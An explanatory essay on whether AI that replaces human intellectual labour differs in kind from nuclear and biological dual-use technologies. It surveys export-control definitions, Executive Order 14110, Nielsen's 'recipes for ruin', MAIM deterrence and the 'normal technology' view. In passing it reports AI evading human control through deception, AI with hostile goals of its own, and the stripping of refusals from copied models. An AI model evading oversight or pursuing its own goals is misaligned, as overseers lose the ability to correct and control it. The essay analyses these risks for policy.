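# Does AI that replaces human intellectual labour differ in kind from dual-use technologies?

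## What dual-use means, and what the question asks

A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military ends or, in a wider sense, both beneficial and harmful ones. Nuclear fission and genetic engineering are the standard examples. Nuclear power stations and bombs rely on the same physics, and a laboratory that can make vaccines can usually make something harmful too. Since the 1940s governments have regulated such technologies through treaties, export licences and inspections. In recent years officials and researchers have often put advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same class.

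It is least obvious that the term "dual-use" fits AI that does intellectual labour in place of people. Intellectual labour is work that produces judgement, analysis, design, writing, code or decisions. Some writers see such AI as another dual-use technology, which governments should handle roughly as they handle uranium and pathogens. Others compare it with electricity, which spread into nearly every industry and which nobody tried to restrict. Another view is that both comparisons miss the point, because a machine that does a person's thinking is in effect an extra worker. Much of this disagreement depends on what people think calling a technology "dual-use" commits them to.

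### Two senses of one label

The older sense of "dual-use" belongs to arms control. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) could trace the exact phrase back only to a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction, whose writers already took the idea for granted. An American expert committee gave the usual definition in the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004): technology intended for civilian use that can also serve military purposes. European Union law, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, has much the same wording and includes software. The US definition, given in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American exports, adds terrorism to the military uses.

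In the wider sense, a technology is dual-use if the same knowledge or equipment can do good or harm, whoever holds it. This usage took hold in the life sciences, in good part because *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* helped to shift concern from exported goods to research itself, as *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* recounts.

The two senses differ in practice, as nuclear fission shows. In the arms-control sense, the overlap is in the equipment. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. At three to five per cent it fuels most power stations, and further passes through the same kind of machine can bring it to the roughly ninety per cent that bomb designers want. In the wider sense, the overlap is in the knowledge. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) describes physicists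 around the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, who thought their work might deter war and feared it might lead to unjustified nuclear attacks. Both outcomes are military, so sorting uses into civilian and military would miss the physicists' dilemma.

The usual biological example is mousepox. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, describes how Australian scientists in 2001 engineered a strain of this mouse virus that killed all the vaccinated mice and 60 per cent of those with genetic resistance. The work might have helped to control plagues of rodents. It might also have helped someone to modify a related virus that infects people, most obviously smallpox. A state weapons programme could exploit the result, which makes the research dual-use in the arms-control sense. A terrorist or a murderer could exploit it too, but only the wider sense of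 dual-use covers the murderer. Evans mentions three Americans whom police arrested in 2014 for extracting the poison ricin from castor beans; one case involved a plot against a romantic rival.

The wider sense is more useful for AI, since fraud and sabotage by private people matter as much as military use. But "harmful" is a value judgement, and Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens complain that people who apply the label often slip from describing a technology to condemning it. Their example is a brain scanner that doctors use to assess soldiers after blast injuries, which is a military use that hardly anyone would call bad.

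In 2000 the molecular biologist Matthew Meselson, in a passage that the National Research Council committee quotes, observed that people had exploited metallurgy, explosives, internal combustion, aviation, electronics and nuclear energy for hostile purposes as well as peaceful ones. If he was right, nearly every important technology is dual-use. AI is too, but saying so settles very little, since metallurgy is also dual-use and no international inspectors monitor it. The question is whether the method of control that governments developed for nuclear and biological technology also suits AI.

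### Four assumptions behind the controls

That method makes sense only if certain things are true of the technology. No treaty lists them. The four below are inferred from how the controls work, and together they are called "the dual-use model" here.

1. A human user decides what the technology does.
2. Harm comes from harmful use or from accident, and not from wide peaceful use.
3. Doing harm takes physical things or scarce skill, and governments can control these.
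4. Experts and operators have to cooperate before the harm can happen.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 depends on the intent of the human user. Its signatories may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they may study the same organisms for peaceful or protective purposes. The flask and the bacteria can be identical in a lawful laboratory and an unlawful one, so inspectors and lawyers look for a person's purpose. Dual-use technologies can also cause harm that nobody intended. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 while its operators were running a safety test, and a virus that escapes from a laboratory goes on spreading without orders from anyone. Governments dealt with such accidents through containment buildings and biosafety rules. But neither a runaway reactor nor an escaped virus chooses among plans or adjusts its methods to get round the people trying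 to stop it.

The exemption for peaceful use resembles a provision of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties affirm each other's right to civilian nuclear energy. Diplomats could promise this because they thought of peaceful use as the benefit and diversion to weapons as the danger. The standard way of estimating risk, which Evans describes, makes the same division. For each possible use of a piece of research, an assessor multiplies how likely the use is by how good or bad its result would be, then adds up the products for helpful and harmful uses together.

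Expected value = (likelihood of use 1 × value of its result) + (likelihood of use 2 × value of its result) + …

A sum of benefits and harms counts a vaccine as a plus and an epidemic as a minus, so the total rises as vaccination spreads. Such a sum doesn't naturally include a benefit that becomes a harm because too many people enjoy it, although an analyst could add one.

Peaceful use was never harmless. More reactors and laboratories mean more chances of a meltdown or an escaped pathogen. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the medical school in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox, and investigators traced the virus to a research laboratory on the floor below hers. The assumption allows for such accidents. Antibiotics are harder to reconcile with it, because their large-scale use breeds resistant bacteria even when doctors and farmers use them as intended and no accident occurs. Governments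 treat resistance as a public health problem and leave it out of arms control, which suggests that the dual-use model does not cover it.

The model works best for physical things. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make and fairly easy to guard. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, points out that export controls grew up around physical items because weapons had always depended on them. The model fits biology less well. The National Research Council committee called it "futile" to imagine that anyone could physically restrict pathogens as states restrict fissile material. The organisms grow in nature, the equipment is on general sale, and by 2004 high-school students were already doing routine experiments with recombinant DNA. Skill remained a barrier,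 including the kind that people learn at the bench and cannot get from written instructions. Evans thought that synthetic biology, which tries to make biology a branch of engineering with standard parts, might gradually remove even that barrier. He doubted that export controls or professional codes would do much good among amateurs.

Large weapons programmes have needed many people to cooperate. By the early 1990s more than 60,000 people were working in the Soviet biological weapons complex, according to the National Research Council committee, and the main division of the much smaller American programme of the Second World War had 3,900 at its peak. Any of them could in principle have refused, leaked or defected, as could the Manhattan Project physicists who had doubts. Evans argues that most uses of research are joint actions, in which many people have to play their parts. A vaccine, for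 example, needs researchers, manufacturers, regulators, nurses and willing patients. He grants that a lone fanatic with a plague might need nobody, and the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected twenty-two people in the United States and killed five, showed how little organisation an attack could require. Even when a programme needs many people, they may not refuse to take part. The size of the Soviet programme gave outsiders many possible informants, but tens of thousands of people still worked on it in secret and mostly did not use their power to obstruct it, although it broke a treaty their own government had helped to write.

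None of the four assumptions was ever perfectly true, so a test that demanded perfection would find a "difference in kind" everywhere. A more sensible rule is that AI differs in kind from dual-use technologies if some feature of it makes one of these assumptions false, and only in degree if the feature makes the assumption harder to apply. One rough way to tell is to ask whether more of the same control would fix the problem. If smugglers get better at hiding centrifuge parts, customs officers can search more containers, and the assumption about physical things still holds. If someone could do the damage without rare skills or anything that crosses a border, more searches would not help.

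By this test, biology differs from nuclear technology in degree. Pathogens are far harder to guard than plutonium, but the assumption requires only physical things or scarce skill, and the skill stayed scarce. An assumption can also fail for one use of a technology and hold for the rest, as the antibiotics show, so a single answer for "AI" as a whole would be suspect.

### Why one comparison is not enough

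Electricity belongs to a different category, which economists call general-purpose technologies. People use these across most of the economy, and they keep improving and prompt further inventions. Households first wanted electricity for light. Factory owners then rebuilt their plants around electric motors, and engineers later developed refrigerators, radio and computers. A general-purpose technology can also be dual-use; electronics and internal combustion are both on Meselson's list.

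A technology's effect on people's work depends on whether it is a substitute or a complement. A substitute does the work in a person's place, as a dishwasher does for someone who washed dishes by hand. A complement makes the person's own work more valuable, as a good knife does for a cook. The same product can be a substitute for some people and a complement for others. The spreadsheet took over the work of clerks who added up columns, but it made the work of accountants who knew how to use the totals more valuable.

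If AI puts large numbers of people out of work through lawful and successful everyday use, then the assumption about wide peaceful use is false for AI. AI would then differ in kind from dual-use technologies such as atomic bombs and engineered viruses, which do not put people out of work in this way. But that difference need not be new, since steam-driven looms ruined the handloom weavers in the nineteenth century, also through lawful and successful use. The place to look for remedies would then be the history of factories, schools and trade unions.

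Comparing AI with electricity alone would mislead in the opposite direction. It would capture the slow, economy-wide changes but miss the possibility that a handful of people do catastrophic harm, which dual-use controls are meant to prevent. So AI should be compared with both kinds of technology. The claim that it differs in kind from both holds only if AI has a trait that fissile material and the steam engine lack, and that trait makes one of the four assumptions false.

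### How the label entered AI policy

The phrase acquired legal standing in AI policy on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The definition of a "dual-use foundation model", as it stands in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), has two parts. The first is technical. The model has been through training on broad data. It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its own training material, without people labelling each example. It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and it applies across a wide range of contexts. The second part concerns danger. The model performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

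- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws across a wide range of targets;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse.

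The examples about weapons and cyberattacks fit the dual-use model because a person wants to do harm and the software supplies skill that used to be scarce. Evading human control fits less well, since the model assumes that a human user decides, and an AI system can evade control without a user directing it to. The phrase about a wide range of contexts is close to the first part of the definition of a general-purpose technology. The order's definition leaves out harm to workers. Biden's drafters did worry about this, and the opening section of the same order warns that irresponsible use of AI could "displace and disempower workers", but they dealt with employment under separate headings. In effect, they used "dual-use" to cover harms from misuse and addressed harms from ordinary use elsewhere.

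The label was used loosely from the start. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy, used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms in a report on models that anyone can download, though it noted that not all foundation models display dual-use capabilities. CFG found that the European Union's AI Act does not use the label, and that none of the main multilateral control regimes explicitly classified advanced AI models as dual-use.

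It did not last long in American policy either. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, in a long list of rescissions (Federal Register, 2025). His own order of 2 June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), uses a different category, the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models fall into it, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order contains nothing about models that evade human control. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service nonetheless interprets the order as treating advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools, and compares them with sensors, lasers and avionics.

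## The view that AI is a dual-use technology like nuclear and biological ones

People who class AI with uranium and pathogens usually mean that it could help a few people do harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a great epidemic, and that governments should learn from how they handled those earlier dangers. Military uses alone would not put AI in this class, since lasers have them too. The most general argument for this view comes from Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer at the Astera Institute, a science nonprofit. Nielsen starts with science as a whole and comes to AI later.

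### Why understanding cuts both ways

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen observes that as people understand the world more deeply, they build more powerful technologies, which let individuals and small groups do more good and more harm. He doubts that anyone can have the good without the harm. He follows the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to "separate the lions from the lambs".

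The atomic bomb shows how understanding can uncover a danger almost nobody suspected. Two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry, destroy a city when someone brings them together in the right way. This sounds absurd to anyone who doesn't know about relativity and particle physics. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that the bomb would never go off.

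Nielsen extends the argument to machines in a 2025 talk, *ASI existential risk*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In a passage that interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025) quotes, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. Helpful truths are immensely valuable, so people will want machines that are good at finding truths.
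2. Dangerous truths lie close to the helpful ones, because "deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use".
3. A machine that is good at finding the helpful truths will therefore find dangerous ones as well, perhaps centuries before people would have.

Nielsen calls the worst of these truths "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. If AI finds one, Nielsen thinks it matters rather little whether the AI obeys its user, since an obedient AI could do enormous damage on behalf of a doomsday cult. In a passage from his 2026 essay *Which Future?* that the blogger Lydia Nottingham quotes, he compares trying to build a powerful AI that shares human values to trying to make matches "safe" for fire.

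The argument depends mostly on its second step, and the evidence for that step is historical. Nielsen told the Future of Life Institute, in the podcast episode *Could Powerful AI Break Our Fragile World?* (2025), that he was to some extent describing an empirical fact: over millennia, deep understanding has always given people new opportunities to change the world. This is decent evidence that harmful uses will turn up, but weaker evidence that they will be cheap, since fission fits the same pattern and a bomb still takes an industrial plant.

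Nielsen admits that he relies on intuition at this point, and suspects that physicists and chemists share it more readily than economists do. He also sees that the claim is hard to prove, because if someone can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take a superhuman machine. A difficulty for the third step is that science needs observations and experiments as well as intelligence, and some of these take years. Nielsen expects that AI will remove many such bottlenecks and that new ones will appear.

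If every step holds, AI is dual-use in the way that chemistry is, but it doesn't follow that the controls on uranium would suit it. It may even follow that they wouldn't. A recipe for ruin, by definition, takes no scarce material and no rare skill, so discovering one would make the third assumption of the dual-use model false, even if a human chemist found it first. But if AI makes such discoveries much more likely, Nielsen has given equally good reasons to call AI dual-use and to doubt that the usual controls would contain it.

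### A strategy modelled on the Cold War

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents a more hopeful version of the view. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology rather than with electricity. They fear that terrorists will get hold of AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists, and that great powers will fight if one of them seems about to pull far ahead. Their strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

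Hendrycks and his co-authors model deterrence on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared to launch its missiles because the other could still destroy it in return. They call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate its rivals, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would act to prevent it. They could do so because a large AI project depends on data centres that are fairly easy to disrupt. They might begin with espionage, escalate to covert sabotage and then open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If the theory is right, no government makes an all-out bid for superintelligence, because each can foresee this response.

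Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by borrowing from nuclear practice. Rivals would explain in advance how they would escalate a conflict, so that nobody mistakes a spying operation for the start of a war. Companies would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos.

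MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it is finished. A closer precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq went on pursuing a bomb in secret. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly predicts that threats of sabotage might delay the most advanced AI systems for a while but would not halt progress permanently. They would also risk military escalation. If developers hardened their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. The paper does credit deterrence with discouraging a race, since each side would be slowing the other down.

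In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They add that states would probably threaten sabotage with or without a doctrine, so it is sensible to make those threats less dangerous. This is a plausible account of states' motives, but it doesn't settle what should trigger sabotage. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas rivals would have to judge from outside whether a training run was a bid for world dominance or a commercial product, and the two might look much the same.

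The second part, nonproliferation, is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors and has the clearest precedents. Officials would license and track advanced AI chips roughly as they do enriched uranium. Developers would guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it, as weapons laboratories guard bomb designs. They would also build in safeguards to prevent users from getting help with pathogens.

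The nearest nuclear counterpart to these safeguards is perhaps the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a warhead. In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and they quote a former White House official, Jason Matheny, who wants to find its equivalent for AI. In biology, companies that sell synthetic DNA similarly check their orders for dangerous sequences. Whether such controls can work on chips and software is a practical question. But they all presuppose something that a responsible person can keep hold of, such as a chip or a file, so they depend on the third assumption that Nielsen's recipes would undermine.

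Competitiveness has the weakest precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, and they want the United States to make more advanced chips at home instead of depending on Taiwan. One Cold War parallel is the American effort to contain and outproduce the Soviet Union. But no government tried to make its country richer by putting plutonium into ordinary workplaces. Their strategy treats AI partly like uranium, which must be kept from terrorists, and partly like electricity, which businesses and armies should use as widely as possible.

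Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also makes a much blunter nuclear comparison about chips in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that nobody should sell advanced chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. Some people defend such sales because they spread American technology around the world. Amodei likens this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He thinks that chips are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, that China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity, and that those years are probably the critical ones.

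Amodei's comparison of chips to warheads seems to be about the stakes. He fears that an autocratic government could use AI to make its rule permanent and perhaps to conquer other countries. Taken literally, the comparison fails, because a warhead is a finished weapon, while a chip is a component with many peaceful uses. A centrifuge would have been a closer comparison. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since his company competes with Chinese developers.

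His own list of dangers includes some that the nuclear comparison doesn't cover. He asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and to consider five things that might go wrong. Two involve someone misusing AI as a tool: terrorists might cause mass destruction, or a state or company might seize power. Dual-use controls were not designed for the other three: the geniuses might have hostile goals of their own, their peaceful work might cause mass unemployment, and very rapid change might destabilise society indirectly.

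### What scholars use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by the political scientist Sophia Hatz, reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English, then followed up the reference lists of what she found. A study had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works on extending existing law to particular applications such as AI-enabled weapons.

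The studies fall into four problem areas:

- The early years of a powerful technology. Several studies look at physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret. Toby Ord infers from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers could not rely on secrecy to give them time for safety work.
- International security. MAIM belongs here, as does Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits broadly and restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out.
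- International institutions and agreements. Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as their model, although most of the analyses also stress how badly it would fit.
- Safety rules within a country. Some researchers would have AI developers demonstrate that certain risks are below a set threshold, as operators of nuclear plants must. Others borrow from the law on liability for nuclear accidents.

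Hatz lists many differences between the two technologies, including the speed of AI progress, the dominance of private companies and the difficulty of monitoring software. Her main finding is that the comparison is still useful as a source of concepts. For example, Stafford and colleagues combined the theory of nuclear arms races with that of patent races, and found that investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

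The nuclear comparison also gives reason for caution. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to lock in American superiority. A rival might well see a similar plan for AI the same way. But because statesmen once seriously discussed giving up the bomb, proposals such as an international monopoly over AI chips are more respectable.

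All this is compatible with a difference in kind. As Hatz points out, finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies are unlike is also a valuable lesson. Someone who thinks that AI breaks every assumption of the dual-use model could therefore accept her whole finding. Her method of selection also favours the analogy. A writer who thinks the analogy worthless is unlikely to produce a careful study of nuclear history with recommendations attached, so most such writers are probably missing from the 43.

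### Whether a civilian side remains

Inspectors can tell civilian from military uses more easily in nuclear technology than they could in AI, because a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this distinction. They see no such distinction in AI, since the system that helps scientists make a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

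Bächle and Bareis go further in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, declaring in the introduction that the boundary between civilian and military technology "no longer exists". If so, the term "dual-use" is out of date, because there is no longer a separate civilian side. One reason they give is universality, meaning that the open-ended functions that make a chatbot useful have long been used in weapons. Another is autonomy, since machines can now identify, track and engage an enemy without human involvement.

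AI's ability to do nearly anything makes it no more inherently violent than inherently medical, and Bächle and Bareis grant that these technologies can serve medicine, research and education. Biology never had a firm line between civilian and military equipment either, which is why the Biological Weapons Convention's prohibitions depend on intent. The lack of such a line makes AI more like biology than nuclear power, but this is a difference of degree.

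The point about autonomy is more serious, because there is less human intent to judge when a machine selects its own targets. But a person still decides to send the drone. The first assumption holds as long as machines choose only how to achieve goals that people set.

### Fear, and the temptation to nationalise

The nuclear comparison might also be harmful because it is too persuasive. In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Elon Musk has called AI a significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero, who report both claims, noted in 2024 that AI had not yet caused mass deaths. If officials come to think that AI companies privately own something like nuclear weapons, they may decide that the state should own it instead. Congress set a precedent in 1946 when it gave the federal government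 a monopoly over fissile material. Hatz cites a 2024 proposal for a government-led AI effort like the Manhattan Project.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that it rests on the scale of the harm, not the mechanism. Hatz found that authors often justify the comparison this way. If AI could help someone kill millions of people, alarm is justified even though software causes harm differently from a bomb. This is a fair answer to the charge of exaggeration if the estimate of scale is right, but for now that estimate is a forecast.

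But if the comparison rests only on the scale of the danger, it gives no reason to copy nuclear controls in particular. Governments should try harder to prevent larger dangers, but the right measures depend on how the danger arises. An asteroid could kill as many people as a nuclear war, and export licences would not help to stop it.

Scale doesn't help with the worry about seizure either, because a government that believes the danger is enormous has more reason to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues have a better answer. They reject both nationalisation and a Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that rivals would see a state-run crash programme as a bid for dominance and try to sabotage it. They therefore treat the nuclear analogy as a reason against seizure. But their conclusion depends on MAIM, and a government that thought its data centres were safe from sabotage could draw the opposite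 conclusion from the same history.

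## The view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity

People who compare AI with electricity mostly accept that criminals and armies will misuse it. They expect the larger effects, good and bad, to come from ordinary use in offices, hospitals and factories. They argue that controls modelled on those for uranium would do little to reduce misuse and would hinder other uses.

### Why uranium may be a poor guide

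In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University respond to technology leaders who want an international agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear sites. They think the comparison between AI and nuclear technology fails on scope, access and strategic value.

AI has uses in every sector, and Horowitz and Kahn expect most of them to be commercial. Even armies will mainly want it for jobs such as helping officers make decisions. Nuclear fission has a narrower range of uses. Its most important use in world politics is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

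Access depends on excludability, the economists' term for how far anyone can control who gets a resource. Governments can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. The closest equivalent in AI is compute, the specialised chips that train and run models. One Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from a single Dutch firm. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that compute will remain this excludable. Smugglers already take advanced chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware.

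Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves, as engines and machine guns did. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. The deterrence strategy of Hendrycks and his co-authors is designed for that case, so the two sides disagree as much about whether superintelligence will give such a lead as about whether AI resembles nuclear weapons.

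Only the argument about access bears directly on the dual-use model. Metallurgy also has enormous scope, but Meselson counted it among the technologies that people had used for hostile purposes. Gradual value does not rule out controls either, since export lists already set thresholds for properties such as the accuracy of machine tools.

### Physicists who can be copied

Horowitz and Kahn take seriously the worry that AI could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, though they think it may turn out to be hypothetical. They add that AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to acquire. Another is having more people with physics doctorates, and they point out that "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons".

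This is nearly true, with some exceptions. Since 2007, Britain has required many foreign students to obtain clearance before postgraduate work in subjects relevant to such weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid for civilian research by its weapons scientists, partly so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. But governments leave most physicists alone, and can do so because physicists take years to train, do one job at a time, would probably refuse to build a bomb for a stranger, and would leave traces if they agreed.

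AI models don't have these limits. Anyone with a model's weights can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who removes the refusals from one copy can duplicate that copy. Horowitz and Kahn say that technical knowledge "can be copied and shared indefinitely", meaning that controls would not fully stop AI from spreading. They are probably right, but the ease of copying also weakens their comparison. Society could tolerate unregulated physicists partly because there were so few of them.

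The comparison with electricity holds up better for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. AI that did the work of a thousand physicists would still not supply uranium, whereas the scarcity of skilled people has done more to prevent biological weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) is more pessimistic, even about nuclear weapons. It argues that general-purpose models spread tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by practice, for the price of consumer electronics, while better detection equipment stays expensive. This is a strong claim, because tacit knowledge is what written instructions fail to convey. Tests of what people can do in a workshop or laboratory with a model's help would support it better than tests of what a model can answer.

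### Industrialisation and its weapons

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, came to the subject through a dispute over who should control the technology. In 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The commentator Ben Thompson argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have an incentive to destroy that company.

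In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), Patel replies that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialisation. By Thompson's logic, governments could have requisitioned any factory during the Industrial Revolution and ruined any manufacturer who objected. Free societies did not generally work that way. When President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no such power.

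Industrialisation also produced aerial bombing, chemical weapons and eventually nuclear ones. According to Patel, societies coped by banning or regulating those particular uses, without putting all industry under state control. He would treat AI the same way. Legislators would ban destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, that would be unacceptable if a person did them. They would also limit governments' use of AI, especially for surveillance.

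The history supports Patel only in part. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* matches past technologies with the agreements that governed them. Chemistry fits Patel's account, since states renounced poison gas and kept their chemical industries. Fission, one of his own examples, doesn't fit, because inspectors watch the material as well as the weapon, and Congress at first made fissile material a federal monopoly. Governments seem to have moved from controlling the use to controlling the material when a single use could destroy a city and the material was scarce enough to guard. If a single use of AI could ever do that much damage, but AI didn't depend on anything scarce enough to guard, neither precedent would help much.

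Patel expects many companies to compete at every level of the industry. He says he would change his mind if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and he agrees that such an organisation should not be a private company. His comparison with steam is about who should control AI. He clearly expects AI's effects to go further than steam's did, since he thinks AI will make up 99 per cent of the workforce in business, government and the armed forces within 20 years. No steam engine could have replaced a mill's manager, its customers' lawyers and the factory inspector.

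### Invention, application and adoption

The fullest statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will take decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

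In their main argument, Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that people often lump together as "AI progress". Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and adoption spreads through the economy as organisations rearrange themselves. In law, for instance, the model comes first, then a research tool built on it, and much later law firms change how they train juniors and bill clients. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates in the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can infer remarkably little about legal practice from this, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge, while a task such as preparing a court filing has no single correct answer.

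They give several reasons why the later stages are slow:

- Mistakes can be dangerous. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew.
- Some learning has to happen in the real world. A game-playing program can practise against itself for a few hours and surpass every human player. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each round of practice had to be safe enough for public roads.
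- Organisations have to change. Much of what a firm knows exists nowhere in writing, and electrification shows how long reorganisation can take. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

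Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on AI use date from 2024, and AI has spread a good deal since, but their argument doesn't depend on those figures. They say it would hold even if research on AI methods sped up without limit. That is true only if AI can't do much of the work of adoption itself, by writing the software, learning a firm's habits and fitting into them.

### People as supervisors

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over many tasks and people to move into supervising it. They reason that human power has always come more from tools than from brains, so AI that makes machines more capable also makes the people using them more capable. They think the relevant comparison is between AI alone and people with AI.

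Narayanan and Kapoor again use factories as the precedent, and expect intellectual work to change as manual work did. Most work before the Industrial Revolution was manual, but people in a modern factory monitor assembly lines, program robots, check quality and deal with breakdowns. With AI, people would likewise spend more of their time specifying what they want and checking that they got it. Supervisors would audit systems before use, give each one access only to what its task requires, and install automatic cut-offs. They would not approve every decision, because people asked to do that soon start approving without checking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to mostly take these measures unprompted, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

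To make their view testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, claims that both predictions are already failing. It cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and an experiment in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates. The experiment does not refute the prediction about persuasion, because winning a debate is not the same as getting people to act against their own interests. The prediction about forecasting looks more likely to fail.

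The critique also cites chess, where for some years a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because it depends on fast calculation. The critique replies that AI also far outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, a task with no time pressure.

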